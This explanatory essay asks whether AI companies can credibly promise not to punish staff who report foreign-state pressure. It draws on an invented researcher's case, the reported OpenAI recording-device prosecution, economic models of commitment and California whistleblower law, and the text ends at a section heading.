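# Can an AI company bind itself not to punish staff who report foreign pressure?

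## What is the promise, and why might an employee doubt it?

A no-fault promise is an employer's promise not to punish employees for reporting foreign pressure. Foreign pressure means an approach, recruitment attempt, demand or threat that comes from a foreign state, or someone acting for one, and targets an employee or the employee's family. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have an obvious use for such a promise, because other governments want their model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), training methods and business plans. Many of their staff have relatives abroad, and a state that cannot get into the network may pressure an employee instead. That employee usually knows about it before anyone else at the company. But most of these companies are American and can dismiss most of their staff at any time, so it is hard for them to make the promise in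 a form that anyone should rely on.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher named Dana trains language models at an AI company in San Francisco. The company is a private employer, meaning a non-government business, whether or not its stock is publicly traded. Dana works on an H-1B, a visa for skilled foreign workers that depends on her job. Her father lives alone in the city where she grew up.

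One afternoon two officials visit an employee's father. They politely ask what his daughter works on, who her manager is and when she is next coming home, and they leave a phone number. They make no threats and don't ask for any files. He calls her that night, more flattered than worried.

Dana can already report the date, the questions, the phone number, and what her father said in reply. She could tell her manager, the company's security or legal staff, or, if the company has one, an ombudsperson (a neutral, confidential adviser outside the management line). She could also go directly to the FBI, or say nothing.

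Her fears are fairly ordinary. Her manager may take her off the next model "for now". The company may decide that a researcher with a father in that city is an unnecessary risk and let her go three months later in a reorganisation, which would also put her right to stay in the country in doubt. The security team may pass her name to the FBI. Somebody may talk, and the officials may learn that her father told her and that she told her employer.

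The people who would receive Dana's report give her some grounds for doubt. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times investigation into how the companies are responding to foreign spying. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. Such people know what a recruitment attempt looks like and would probably give Dana better advice than her manager could, but their job also includes considering whether she is a security risk herself.

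### What the employer undertakes

No employer can remove all of these fears, because it has no say over what the officials do to her father and little over what the FBI does with a tip. The no-fault promise covers only the employer's own conduct, and the word "itself" narrows it much further.

The company promises not to take adverse action against Dana because of her report. Adverse action means anything that leaves her worse off at work, such as dismissal, demotion, or the loss of pay, equity or duties. The company may still dismiss her for another reason. It may also take protective measures, which are restrictions meant to reduce a security risk and not to punish her. Suppose it suspends her access to model weights for six weeks while it finds out who the visitors were. This is sensible, but a researcher without access to the model cannot do much of her job, and a later performance review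 could accurately find that she had produced little. When the suspension starts, Dana has no good way to tell whether it is a precaution or the first step towards dismissing her.

At-will employment makes the promise harder to trust. Most US employees can quit or be fired at any time, without notice or a stated reason, unless a law or contract provides otherwise. An employer therefore often won't have to defend its reason for firing someone. If it does give a reason, that reason may be a pretext, meaning a lawful ground that hides the real one.

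Dana would prefer what economists and political scientists call a credible commitment, a promise that the promiser will still have reason to keep when the time comes. A tenant who pays a deposit to the landlord relies on the landlord's word to get it back. If a third party holds the deposit, the landlord's willingness to return it matters much less. Dana's company may be sincere when it publishes its policy, but she worries about a later day, when a foreign ministry has taken an interest in one employee and an investor or a government customer asks why that employee still has access.

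### Approached, threatened, or already compromised

So far, Dana has only an approach to report. If the officials had told her father that his pension depended on how helpful she was, she would be reporting a threat. If she had already sent them something, such as a list of the people on her team, to make them leave him alone, she would be reporting that she had partly complied.

The no-fault promise covers approaches and threats. In both cases Dana has a relative whom someone could use to pressure her, but she has done nothing wrong, so any punishment would be for reporting or for where she comes from. An employee who has handed over confidential names, however, has probably broken her contract and possibly the law. Keeping her on would be an amnesty, because the company would be forgiving what she did as well as welcoming her report, and it could not stop prosecutors from charging her.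 There may be a decent case for an amnesty, since the company most needs to hear from the employee who has given up a little information, but it is a much larger promise.

The line is blurrier for Dana. Over the years she has told her father roughly what she does, and he told the visitors. She may not know whether that counts as disclosure, or whether answering the officials with "sorry, very busy at the moment" would put her in contact with a foreign government. An employee who cannot tell whether she has already complied has a reason to keep quiet, and the longer she does, the worse her eventual report looks, because the security team will want to know why she waited. So a company that limits its promise to approaches and threats has to spell out what it counts as compliance, or some of the employees it meant to protect will not report.

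### The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan

The industry's best-known recent case involves a foreign state's interest in an employee, though it is not about reporting. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that security footage shows Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty.

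Most of what prosecutors say about Alfozan's Saudi contacts comes from their arguments for keeping him in custody. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a detention memo in which they allege that he was in frequent WhatsApp contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!", and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly said not until his stock vested. The memo also alleges that a Saudi military official paid for his family's flight out of the country after the arrest.

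Prosecutors went further in later filings, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Financial Times. They allege that Alfozan had contact in August and September with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister himself, and that he used OpenAI's Codex tool to look for details of the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company. His lawyers call him an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. In a November filing, his lawyer argued that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*.

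According to these outlets, prosecutors allege a job offer, flattery and a paid flight, but they do not allege that anyone threatened Alfozan or his relatives. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes their October filing, which leaves open whether he meant to enrich himself, to help a foreign government, or both.

The espionage theory has had mixed results in court since then. According to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*, prosecutors said in November that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. The following week, one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse still released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying there was no "spy story" before him at that point. In December, the government asked a judge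 to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

OpenAI says it dismissed Alfozan on the day of his arrest, after identifying him as the person who planted the device. It did not dismiss him for reporting anything, and no account of the case describes him telling the company about the royal's offers. So it would be unfair to OpenAI to treat the case as a test of a no-fault promise.

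The case may still weigh on someone like Dana. The charge concerns a recorder, but months of messages from a well-connected compatriot became an argument for holding him without bail. Many expatriate engineers probably have similar messages. The newspapers were less careful than the complaint, and Combs (2026) has the suspicion of spying in its headline, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. An employee could conclude that she should report contact before somebody else finds it. She could as easily conclude that contact with officials from home looks bad no matter who reports it, and that she should delete the thread. Her choice probably depends on what she thinks her employer will do.

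Alfozan was also the only Saudi employee at OpenAI. A company can take an employee's name off a report, but the report still identifies them if it names the country and no one else on staff comes from there.

### How many people this concerns

Foreign states have recruited technology staff before. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. Constantin's roundup of recent cases includes a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, the data-analysis company. That case is closer to intimidation than anything alleged about Alfozan.

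Anthropic has told investors about the risk. The registration statement for its share offering, public since 26 October 2026, warned that employees could come under pressure to share sensitive data with external actors, as paraphrased in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Constantin's paraphrase is more specific: state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. How much weight this deserves is debatable, because companies that go public tend to list any risk they can identify, and Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages. Both paraphrases also describe the pressure only as something that could happen. Anthropic is firmer about fake job applicants, writing that it has already been, and expects to remain, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". The filing is decent evidence that Anthropic considers pressure on its staff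 a risk worth disclosing, but it does not establish that anyone has yet pressured an Anthropic employee.

Dana might be more troubled by another passage, in which Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", this time by the US government. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that the filing does not show that any such action has begun. Still, a foreign researcher who reads the filing learns that her employer thinks her visa could be used to put pressure on the company in a dispute she has no part in.

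Many people are in something like her position, though nobody has published a good count. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That is a loose proxy, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad but leaves out US-born staff with family overseas, whom a foreign state can also reach. Company-level figures are not public. The closest is a Newsweek count, repeated by Hindustan Times, of 219 people approved for H-1B visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, some of whom will have left or changed status.

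### Two tests

Whatever form the promise takes, the first question is whether it binds the employer, meaning that if the company broke it, Dana or someone else could make the company keep it or at least pay for breaking it. The second is whether Dana would believe it on the evening her father rings, knowing only what an employee can know.

Whether a court would enforce a promise is a separate question from whether employees believe it. A well-drafted contract term might hold up in court but not reassure Dana if she has never read it, or if she expects the lawsuit to outlast her visa. A trusted founder might persuade people to report with a speech that no court would enforce, but the trust would last only until the founder left or the first reporter lost her job. Believing an unenforceable promise is worse for the employee, because she will already have reported by the time she discovers the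 problem.

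## Why would an employer break its promise after a report?

Before Dana reports the officials' visit, her company has good reason to promise not to punish her. The promise doesn't require the company to do anything yet, and it may bring in information that the security team could not get any other way. Once she has reported, the company keeps that information even if it treats her badly. It has also learned that a foreign government is interested in her and knows where her father lives. Dismissing her may now look like the easiest way to reduce the risk.

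An employer can break a promise that it meant to keep when it made it. *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) describes the same reversal in ordinary employment. A firm pays workers less than they produce when they are young, on the understanding that it will pay them more than they produce when they are old. This suits both sides at first because it gives young workers a reason to work hard. Decades later, the firm can save money by firing the old workers, who have already done their part.

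A company that foresees this would like to bind itself in advance, but that is hard to do. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the example of a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper knows he will have no reason to keep that promise once he is free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. A company can bind itself by being open to lawsuits. Schelling calls the right to be sued "the power to accept a commitment". Few people, for example, would lend money to a borrower they could not take to court.

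### A small model

How much would the threat of a lawsuit have to add? Let S be the employer's gain from removing the reporter, D the legal cost of breaking the promise, q the chance that the reporter can prove the breach, and R what the employer would lose in future reports and reputation. An employer that cares only about money keeps the promise if

qD + R ≥ S.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the security team thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the officials will get something from Dana that costs the company $700 million. Removing her is then worth $7 million. Replacing her costs $2 million, so S is $5 million. Suppose also that R is $3 million.

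If a breach would cost the company $2 million in legal damages and Dana has a 30 percent chance of proving it, the expected legal cost is $600,000. Adding R brings the company's expected loss to $3.6 million, which is less than the $5 million it gains by breaking its promise, so it breaks the promise. If the damages (D) are $6 million and the chance of proof (q) is 70 percent, the expected loss is $7.2 million and the company keeps its promise. Either change alone would leave the expected loss slightly below $5 million, and the company would still break its promise.

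| Case (illustrative, $ million) | S | D | q | R | qD + R | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak legal claim | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.6 | No |
| Higher damages only | 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 3 | 4.8 | No |
| Easier proof only | 5 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 4.4 | No |
| Higher damages and easier proof | 5 | 6 | 0.7 | 3 | 7.2 | Yes |
| The same, but no colleague finds out | 5 | 6 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.2 | No |
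| The same, but a customer wants her gone | 50 | 6 | 0.7 | 3 | 7.2 | No |

The last case is the hardest to fix. Suppose a large customer threatens to leave unless the company removes Dana, raising S to $50 million. With q still at 0.7, D would have to be about $67 million for the promise to hold. Even if Dana were certain to win, D would have to be $47 million, far more than most employees could hope to recover for losing a job. So a legal penalty that protects an employee from a nervous security team may be useless against a government or an investor with a lot of money at stake.

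The model treats removal as a single act, which makes the employer's promise look more reliable than it is. The company could instead keep Dana on the payroll and never restore the access it suspended. Suppose this gains it $4 million of the $5 million, because she no longer handles anything the officials want. She would lose less than a dismissed employee, so D might be $1 million. She would also have to show that a sensible protective restriction had become a punishment, so q might be 0.1. The expected legal cost would then be $100,000. An employer that has decided to break its promise will probably do it this way, and a promise that covers only dismissal won't help Dana.

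The company would pay D, but a manager or a head of security makes the decision, and that person's incentives may be quite different from the company's. If Dana stays and later leaks something, people will ask who kept her on, but nobody will question the decision to let her go if nothing happens. A manager in that position may want her gone even when the company would do better to keep her. A manager with a model to ship may have the opposite bias and fight hard to keep a good researcher.

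Economists have a general method for making S the smaller side. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, treats commitments of this kind as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, and uses "hostages" to mean valuable things that a party stands to lose if it behaves badly. Dana already stands to lose her salary, her unvested stock and her right to live in the country, all of which depend on the company's goodwill. The company stands to lose very little in return unless qD is large. A contract can raise D by fixing the sum payable, and q by making a breach easier to prove.

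Part of the difficulty with q is that a breach depends on why the company acted, and only the company knows that. Schelling notes that when nobody can observe whether a party has kept a promise, the parties may have to define it by something they can observe, even if they care about something else. His example is an employer who pays a salesman a commission on sales because the employer cannot measure the salesman's effort. An employer could likewise promise to keep the pay and title of an employee who reports unchanged for a year, rather than promise to act from good motives. This would sometimes protect people who deserved to lose their jobs, but anyone could check whether the company had kept its promise.

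### What the employee has to weigh

Dana reports if the benefit to her is greater than pL, where p is the chance, as she sees it, that the company will punish her and L is what she would lose if it did. The benefit might be advice for her father or someone to take over the correspondence with the officials, plus any trouble she avoids if the company would have found out about the visit anyway. Suppose she values all this at $50,000 and L at $1 million, including a figure for having to leave the country. Then she reports only if she thinks the chance of punishment is below 5 percent.

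This standard is so demanding that even a fairly trustworthy company could receive no reports. Suppose a company would keep its promise nine times out of ten, and break it only when a customer or a government made a demand that raised S to $50 million. Dana cannot know in advance whether her case will be the exception. She therefore puts p at 10 percent, which makes her expected loss, pL, $100,000, and she does not report.

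*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) finds something similar for bonuses that an employer promises informally and no court can enforce. Employees can rely on the bonus scheme as described only if the employer would pay even the largest bonus it might owe. Likewise, Dana can rely on a no-fault promise only if the company would keep Dana even when it has the most to lose by doing so. A company might therefore do better to make a weaker promise that Dana might believe, such as "We will keep your job unless the government orders us to remove you."

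Because p is Dana's estimate, the company's real intentions affect it only as far as she can see them. A sincere employer that can't prove its sincerity loses her report just as an insincere one does, so an employer might want D to be large even though it expects never to pay. In the weak-claim example, the company avoids a potential $2 million judgment, but any employee who can do the calculation will expect it to break its promise, and the company won't get the reports the promise was meant to produce.

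### Why reputation adds so little

Where the law is weak, R has to hold the promise up. In ordinary business it often does. Baker and colleagues give the condition precisely. An employer that has informally promised a bonus of b pays it if

b ≤ (V − W) / r,

where V is the employer's yearly profit while the employee goes on trusting it, W is its yearly profit if she never trusts it again, and r is the interest rate. The left side is what the employer saves today by cheating. The right side is the value today of all the future profits it would throw away. In Dana's case, losing reports worth $300,000 a year for ever, at an interest rate of 10 percent, gives the $3 million used for R above. At 50 percent, the same loss is worth only $600,000. An employer that expects to be sold or to run out of money soon should use a rate like that, because it won't be around to suffer most of the loss.

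W matters as well, because an employer loses less from broken trust if it has something to fall back on. Baker and colleagues show that a good enough fallback can make an informal promise impossible to sustain. An AI company that monitors its own staff closely, as some now recruit people to do, has such a fallback because it will still learn about some approaches that nobody reports. Better monitoring makes the company less dependent on Dana's trust, which gives her less reason to trust it.

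Dana's case differs from the bonus case because an employee who loses a promised bonus keeps her job and can punish her employer by working less hard. Once Dana is dismissed, she has no work to withhold. Only her colleagues could then punish the employer, by no longer reporting because of what happened to her.

Foreign merchants faced much the same problem with medieval rulers. A ruler who wanted trade promised merchants safety, but once they arrived with their goods, he could rob them or let others do it. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds emerged because they allowed rulers to make this promise credibly. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter on the same guilds, explains why merchants acting separately could not make the promise credible. A robbed merchant could refuse to come back,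 and the ruler would lose that merchant's taxes. This deterred rulers while trade was small, but as trade grew, each merchant's taxes became a trivial part of the ruler's income, while his goods were as worth stealing as before.

The other merchants therefore had to respond together. They had to hear about the abuse, agree that it was one, and stay away even though a ruler short of merchants had good reason to treat the few who came very well. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish merchants, the Maghribi traders, a 10 percent tariff, double the 5 percent set by Islamic law. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he withdrew the extra charge. They could act together because the tariff applied to all of them and they all knew about it. When a ruler abused only some merchants, the rest often kept trading. The guilds solved this by sharing information and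 punishing members who broke an embargo. Many economic historians see the guilds more as bodies that extracted privileges and shared out the profits, but the reasoning about rulers holds even if they are right.

Dana's colleagues are in a worse position than merchants without a guild. Her report is confidential, as she wants it to be for her father's sake. If the company dismisses her, her colleagues see only someone leaving in a reorganisation. If it treats her well, they see nothing. R is the difference between how many people report after a kept promise and how many report after a broken one. If colleagues can't tell the two apart, R is zero, and the company gets no credit for keeping its promise.

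Some rumours will get out, but they won't be accurate. Colleagues may notice that a researcher from a certain country had two long meetings with the security team and was gone by spring. They may conclude that the company got rid of her even if she left for a better job, and an employer that expects blame either way has less reason to keep its word. A figure of $3 million for R is therefore far too high. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that colleagues learn what really happened, R is worth $300,000 in expectation. That lowers qD + R from $7.2 million to $4.5 million, which is below the $5 million needed for the promise to hold.

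The company could publish totals, for example that 14 people reported an approach last year and all 14 still work there. Staff would have to take its word, and at a small company the totals might help someone guess who had reported. An outsider whom both sides trusted could check the figures. The guild did roughly this for its merchants when it told them which rulers had behaved badly.

If the truth does spread, the damage may reach other companies. Shleifer and Summers point out that when one firm breaks its understandings with its workers, workers elsewhere grow more suspicious of their own employers. Foreign researchers at the leading AI companies often know one another, and a bad story about one company could silence staff at all of them. The company that broke its promise would bear only part of this damage, and its R would include only that part. The industry as a whole therefore has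 a stronger interest in keeping such promises than any single company.

### When self-interest is enough

A good reply to much of this is that an AI company that depends on foreign researchers can't let them think a relative abroad makes them disposable, whether or not any of them ever reports anything. So breaking its promise would hurt the company much more through its reputation than through lost reports.

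Suppose a company employs 500 researchers with close family abroad, and a credible story about Dana's dismissal would drive away 2 percent of them. Replacing those ten people at $2 million each would cost $20 million. With S at $5 million, the company should keep its promise even without a legal penalty, as long as the story has at least a 1 in 4 chance of getting out. That seems quite possible, since Dana could tell her friends once she has left, if she is no longer afraid for her father and hasn't signed anything that forbids it. A company with these numbers might reasonably say that it needs no contract because its employees already have enough leverage.

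The security case for dismissing Dana may also be weaker than it looks. Her report is good evidence that she would report pressure again. Her replacement may well have relatives abroad too, and the company won't know how that person behaves under pressure. If the company dismisses Dana, she leaves with everything she knows, a grievance and perhaps money worries, and the officials still have her father's address. A calm security team might put S close to zero, but a less calm one might put it higher, because some of the gain from dismissing her is relief at no longer having to worry about her.

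Self-interest is most likely to make the company keep its promise when it expects to go on hiring foreign researchers for many years, when those researchers talk to one another, and when no outsider is demanding that Dana go. If only a handful of people could do her job, replacing her might cost more than $7 million, and S would be negative. But a company that keeps its promise when S is $5 million would still break it when S is $50 million. The promise is least secure for employees who are easy to replace and have few friends at work, and they may also be the least able to find another visa sponsor.

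Dana could test the company before she relies on it. Schelling recommends splitting a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can test the other's good faith at little risk. Dana might first report something minor, such as a strange message from a recruiter, and see how the company responds. From a sensible response, she would learn that the security team is competent and polite. She would learn much less about how the company would treat her if she reported a serious approach, since it had almost nothing to gain by punishing her for reporting the recruiter.

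Many people also keep promises when they gain nothing by it. Shleifer and Summers think it implausible that reputation is the only reason to trust a manager. They cite evidence that travellers tip as much in restaurants as regular customers do, although they may never return. They also note that most traditional pension plans raised payments to retirees after the inflation of the late 1970s, though no contract required it. On their account, shareholders deliberately choose managers who will honour understandings with staff, because employees work better for someone they trust. One way to find such a manager is to promote someone who has spent 20 or 30 years in the company and owes a great deal to colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to have anyone with that tenure. But their founders still run them, and a founder who has told several hundred people in person that they can report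 safely may find it very hard to break that promise.

Shleifer and Summers use the same argument to explain how such trust fails. They argue that it works only while the managers who gave their word are secure enough to stay. If those managers keep expensive understandings with staff out of loyalty, an owner who wants to save the money has to replace them, as the buyer does in a hostile takeover. The new owner made no promises to the staff, and part of the premium that buyers pay may come from breaking promises the old managers would have kept. Shleifer and Summers are tentative about how much harm this does, and they limit the argument to hostile takeovers, as distinct from friendly mergers. Still, a new chief executive or a newly powerful investor could be just as indifferent to a predecessor's promises.

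## What may an at-will employer lawfully do to someone who reports foreign pressure?

Suppose a new chief executive wants to fire Dana, and her contract contains only the standard terms. By default, California law lets the company do so. Under section 2922 of the state's Labor Code, as FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* prints it, a job with no fixed term "may be terminated at the will of either party on notice to the other". Notice here just means telling her, so the company does not have to wait or pay severance.

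An at-will employer needs no reason to fire someone or to make her job worse. The company could pass Dana over for promotion, move her from work on the next model to internal tools, or give her less stock than last year. It could also wait and include her in the next round of layoffs. If it cuts 200 jobs at once, it doesn't have to explain why hers is one of them, and companies often pay severance only to people who sign away their right to sue.

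However, an employer may not act for a reason the law forbids, and several laws forbid retaliation, which means punishing someone for reporting wrongdoing. Legislators wrote these laws mostly to protect employees who expose their employer's misconduct. Dana would be reporting what a foreign government did, and her company may have done nothing wrong, so a lawyer defending the company would probably first argue that these laws don't protect her.

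### Whose crime can she report?

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is the one most likely to help Dana. Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a law firm's guide, describes it as covering reports about "virtually any law" by "almost any worker in the state". Under FindLaw's text, current as of January 2025, an employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to anyone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. So Dana's manager, the security team and the FBI all count, but an ombudsperson who only gives advice may not. The company may not adopt a policy that stops her from going to the authorities, and it may not punish her because it thinks she might go.

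The statute did not always protect workers who complained only to their employer. In its 2023 decision in a case against a business called Kolla's, the California Supreme Court describes how a trial judge used an outdated version of the statute and rejected a worker's claim because she had complained to her employer and not to a government agency.

The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. That wording does not limit her to breaches by her employer, though employers have argued otherwise. Recology, a San Francisco waste company, fired Brian McVeigh in 2008 after he told the police and his managers that colleagues were overstating the weight of bottles and cans that customers brought in for cash. Recology pointed to a 2003 preamble in which the legislature wrote about employees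 who believe "their employer is violating laws". Siggins (2013) rejected that argument for the Court of Appeal in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco*, holding that the statute also protects reports of unlawful activity by third parties, partly because an employer may have a financial motive to suppress reports that reflect badly on it.

An AI company could have the same motive, since investors might not like to hear that a foreign government is pressuring its staff. But the third parties Siggins mentioned were contractors and fellow employees, not foreign governments.

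A second case went further. Rosa Lee Cardenas, a dental hygienist, told the police that a co-worker might have stolen her wedding ring at work. Officers visited the dental office twice, and the dentist fired her over the resulting tension. A jury awarded her $117,768 for past economic losses. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California Court Approves Retaliation Protection For Private Police Report*, the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in 2015 and found nothing in section 1102.5 that limits it to crimes connected with the employer's business. On that reading, a report about a foreign official gets the same protection as any other.

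Dana's lawyer cannot cite the decision, though, because the California Supreme Court agreed to review it in December 2015. Under the rules of the time, a grant of review made the lower court's opinion uncitable, according to the University of San Francisco's legal research guide. At the Lectern's *Summary of December 16, 2015 conference report for civil cases* (2015) describes the issue as whether the statute covers any alleged violation of law or only those involving the employer's business activities. The parties then settled, and the court's order in *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian D.D.S* (2016) dismissed the review at their request without answering the question.

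So the point is less settled than *McVeigh* alone suggests. Dana would still have a better argument than Cardenas had, because the officials who visited her father presumably want something that belongs to her employer, whereas the stolen ring in Cardenas's case had nothing to do with dentistry.

### Has anyone committed a crime yet?

The company's lawyer would do better to question whether the officials broke any law. They politely asked an old man about his daughter, in their own country. The federal Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, or try to, for the benefit of a foreign government. Asking for a manager's name falls short of that. Section 1102.5 also covers only breaches of American law, so it would not help Dana if the visit broke only the law of the officials' country.

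She does not have to prove that a crime took place. Siggins relied on earlier decisions that protect "reasonably based suspicions" of illegal activity. She also does not have to name the law she has in mind, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024). But her belief has to be reasonable on the facts she had, and a jury could easily decide that the visit was sinister but not criminal. The company could also describe her report as a conversation about her family circumstances. In an earlier case, a court refused to treat a school principal's reports to her superiors about two teachers as whistleblowing, because they were internal personnel matters.

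Her legal position improves if the officials threaten her family. If they tell her father that his pension depends on her help, and he repeats this to her on the phone, she has good grounds to suspect extortion or an attempt to steal trade secrets. Section 1102.5 probably covers a report she makes then, assuming the culprit can be a foreigner with no connection to the company.

Dana therefore has a legal incentive to wait for a threat before she reports, because her protection is firmer then. The company would rather hear about the first visit, when nobody has done anything irreversible and a little advice might be enough.

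Section 1102.5 also does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. If Dana had sent the officials a description of a training method, the company could discipline her for sending it, even though she reported it herself. A list of her team-mates is probably not a trade secret, but the company could still cite breach of contract as its reason for dismissing her.

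### Is her father's address a lawful reason?

If Dana's report does qualify, the rules of proof favour her. The California Supreme Court set them out in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), in which a paint salesman said he lost his job for reporting a scheme to mistint slow-selling paint. As the Judicial Council of California summarises *Lawson*, Dana must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's decision, even if there were other, legitimate factors. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons" if she had never reported. Under the older approach, which federal courts developed for discrimination cases, the employer had only to state a lawful reason, and the employee then had to show that it was a pretext.

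This helps raise q, the chance of proving a breach. Since 2024, section 98.6 of the Labor Code has also created a presumption of retaliation when the employer acts within 90 days of a protected act, and it appears to cover reports under section 1102.5. Dana feared losing her job in a reorganisation three months after reporting, and the company might avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91.

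Much would then depend on the word "independent". The company could say that it has no objection to her report, which was helpful, and that it moved her because a foreign government has found her father, as it would move anyone in that position. Her lawyer would answer that the company knew about the visit only because she reported it, so it can't show that it would have moved her without the report.

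Taken literally, the test favours Dana. A judge might hesitate to apply it that way, because a company could then never act on a security risk that an employee had disclosed about herself, though it could act on the same facts from the FBI. One compromise would be to allow a short protective measure and treat dismissal as retaliation, but the statute makes no such distinction. The company's defence would be much stronger if it had written a rule about relatives under pressure before she reported, and had applied it to people who never reported anything.

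If the company proves that it would have made the same decision even without retaliation, the employee recovers nothing. Littler, an employment law firm, describes an appeal in which the employee proved that retaliation played a part, but the employer proved this defence. The court refused to award him even his legal fees.

Under the case law that the Judicial Council quotes, she also needs an adverse action that materially affects the terms, conditions or privileges of her job. Minor or trivial slights do not count. Losing access to model weights for six weeks might not be enough, but losing it for a year, followed by a poor review and no promotion, probably would be. In cases between these, she would have to decide whether to sue an employer she still works for.

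McVeigh's experience gives some idea of the evidence needed. His managers had rated him three out of five, then two, and he got no raise. Human resources criticised his "headstrong attitude" in a report that recommended he leave the company at once and did not discuss the weight fraud by that name. These records made him look like a difficult supervisor. But the company fired him three months after he took the matter to its board, and he testified that his manager had locked him in a supply room and threatened to fire him if he kept pushing. The appeal court thought this was enough for a jury to hear. By then, more than four years after his dismissal, he had won only the right to a trial. Dana's security team would probably not threaten her so openly.

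The money is also modest compared with the $5 million that removing Dana was worth to the company in the earlier example. An employer that breaks section 1102.5 owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000, at most one five-hundredth of that gain, and may also have to pay her losses and legal fees. Cardenas's award would not deter an AI company. A researcher with several million dollars of unvested stock might claim much more, but she would have to persuade a court that she would have stayed until it vested.

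### Dismissal against public policy

Dana could also sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. Since *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an oil company employee said he was fired for refusing to take part in price-fixing, Californians have been able to sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy. A successful claim can bring damages for emotional distress and, in bad cases, punitive damages, so D could be much larger than under the statute alone. However, the claim is mainly useful against dismissal and does little to help an employee who keeps the job but stops being given work.

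The policy has to benefit the public, and two California cases about employees who reported to their own management leave Dana's position uncertain. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), an employee warned a vice-president that his new boss was under FBI investigation for embezzling from a previous employer. The state's Supreme Court rejected the tort claim because it held that this information served only the company's private interest. Three years later, an appeal court sided with a man who said his employer had fired him for telling senior management about possible embezzlement and antitrust violations by other staff. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, quotes the court's view that retaliation for responsibly reporting such suspicions "seriously impairs the public interest".

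A warning that foreign officials are interested in the company's researchers could count as serving a private interest or a public one. It protects the company's secrets, but Congress has also made stealing those secrets for a foreign state a serious crime, which suggests a public interest. Dana would strengthen her tort claim by telling the FBI as well as the security team, since a report to law enforcement is hard to describe as serving only her employer. The company, though, might have preferred to hear first and decide for itself whether to call the FBI.

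Staff outside California often have less protection. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) count 44 states with some public-policy exception to at-will employment, but note that courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific violation of a statute. An employee who can only describe a strange visit would have trouble doing that.

### Laws written for AI companies

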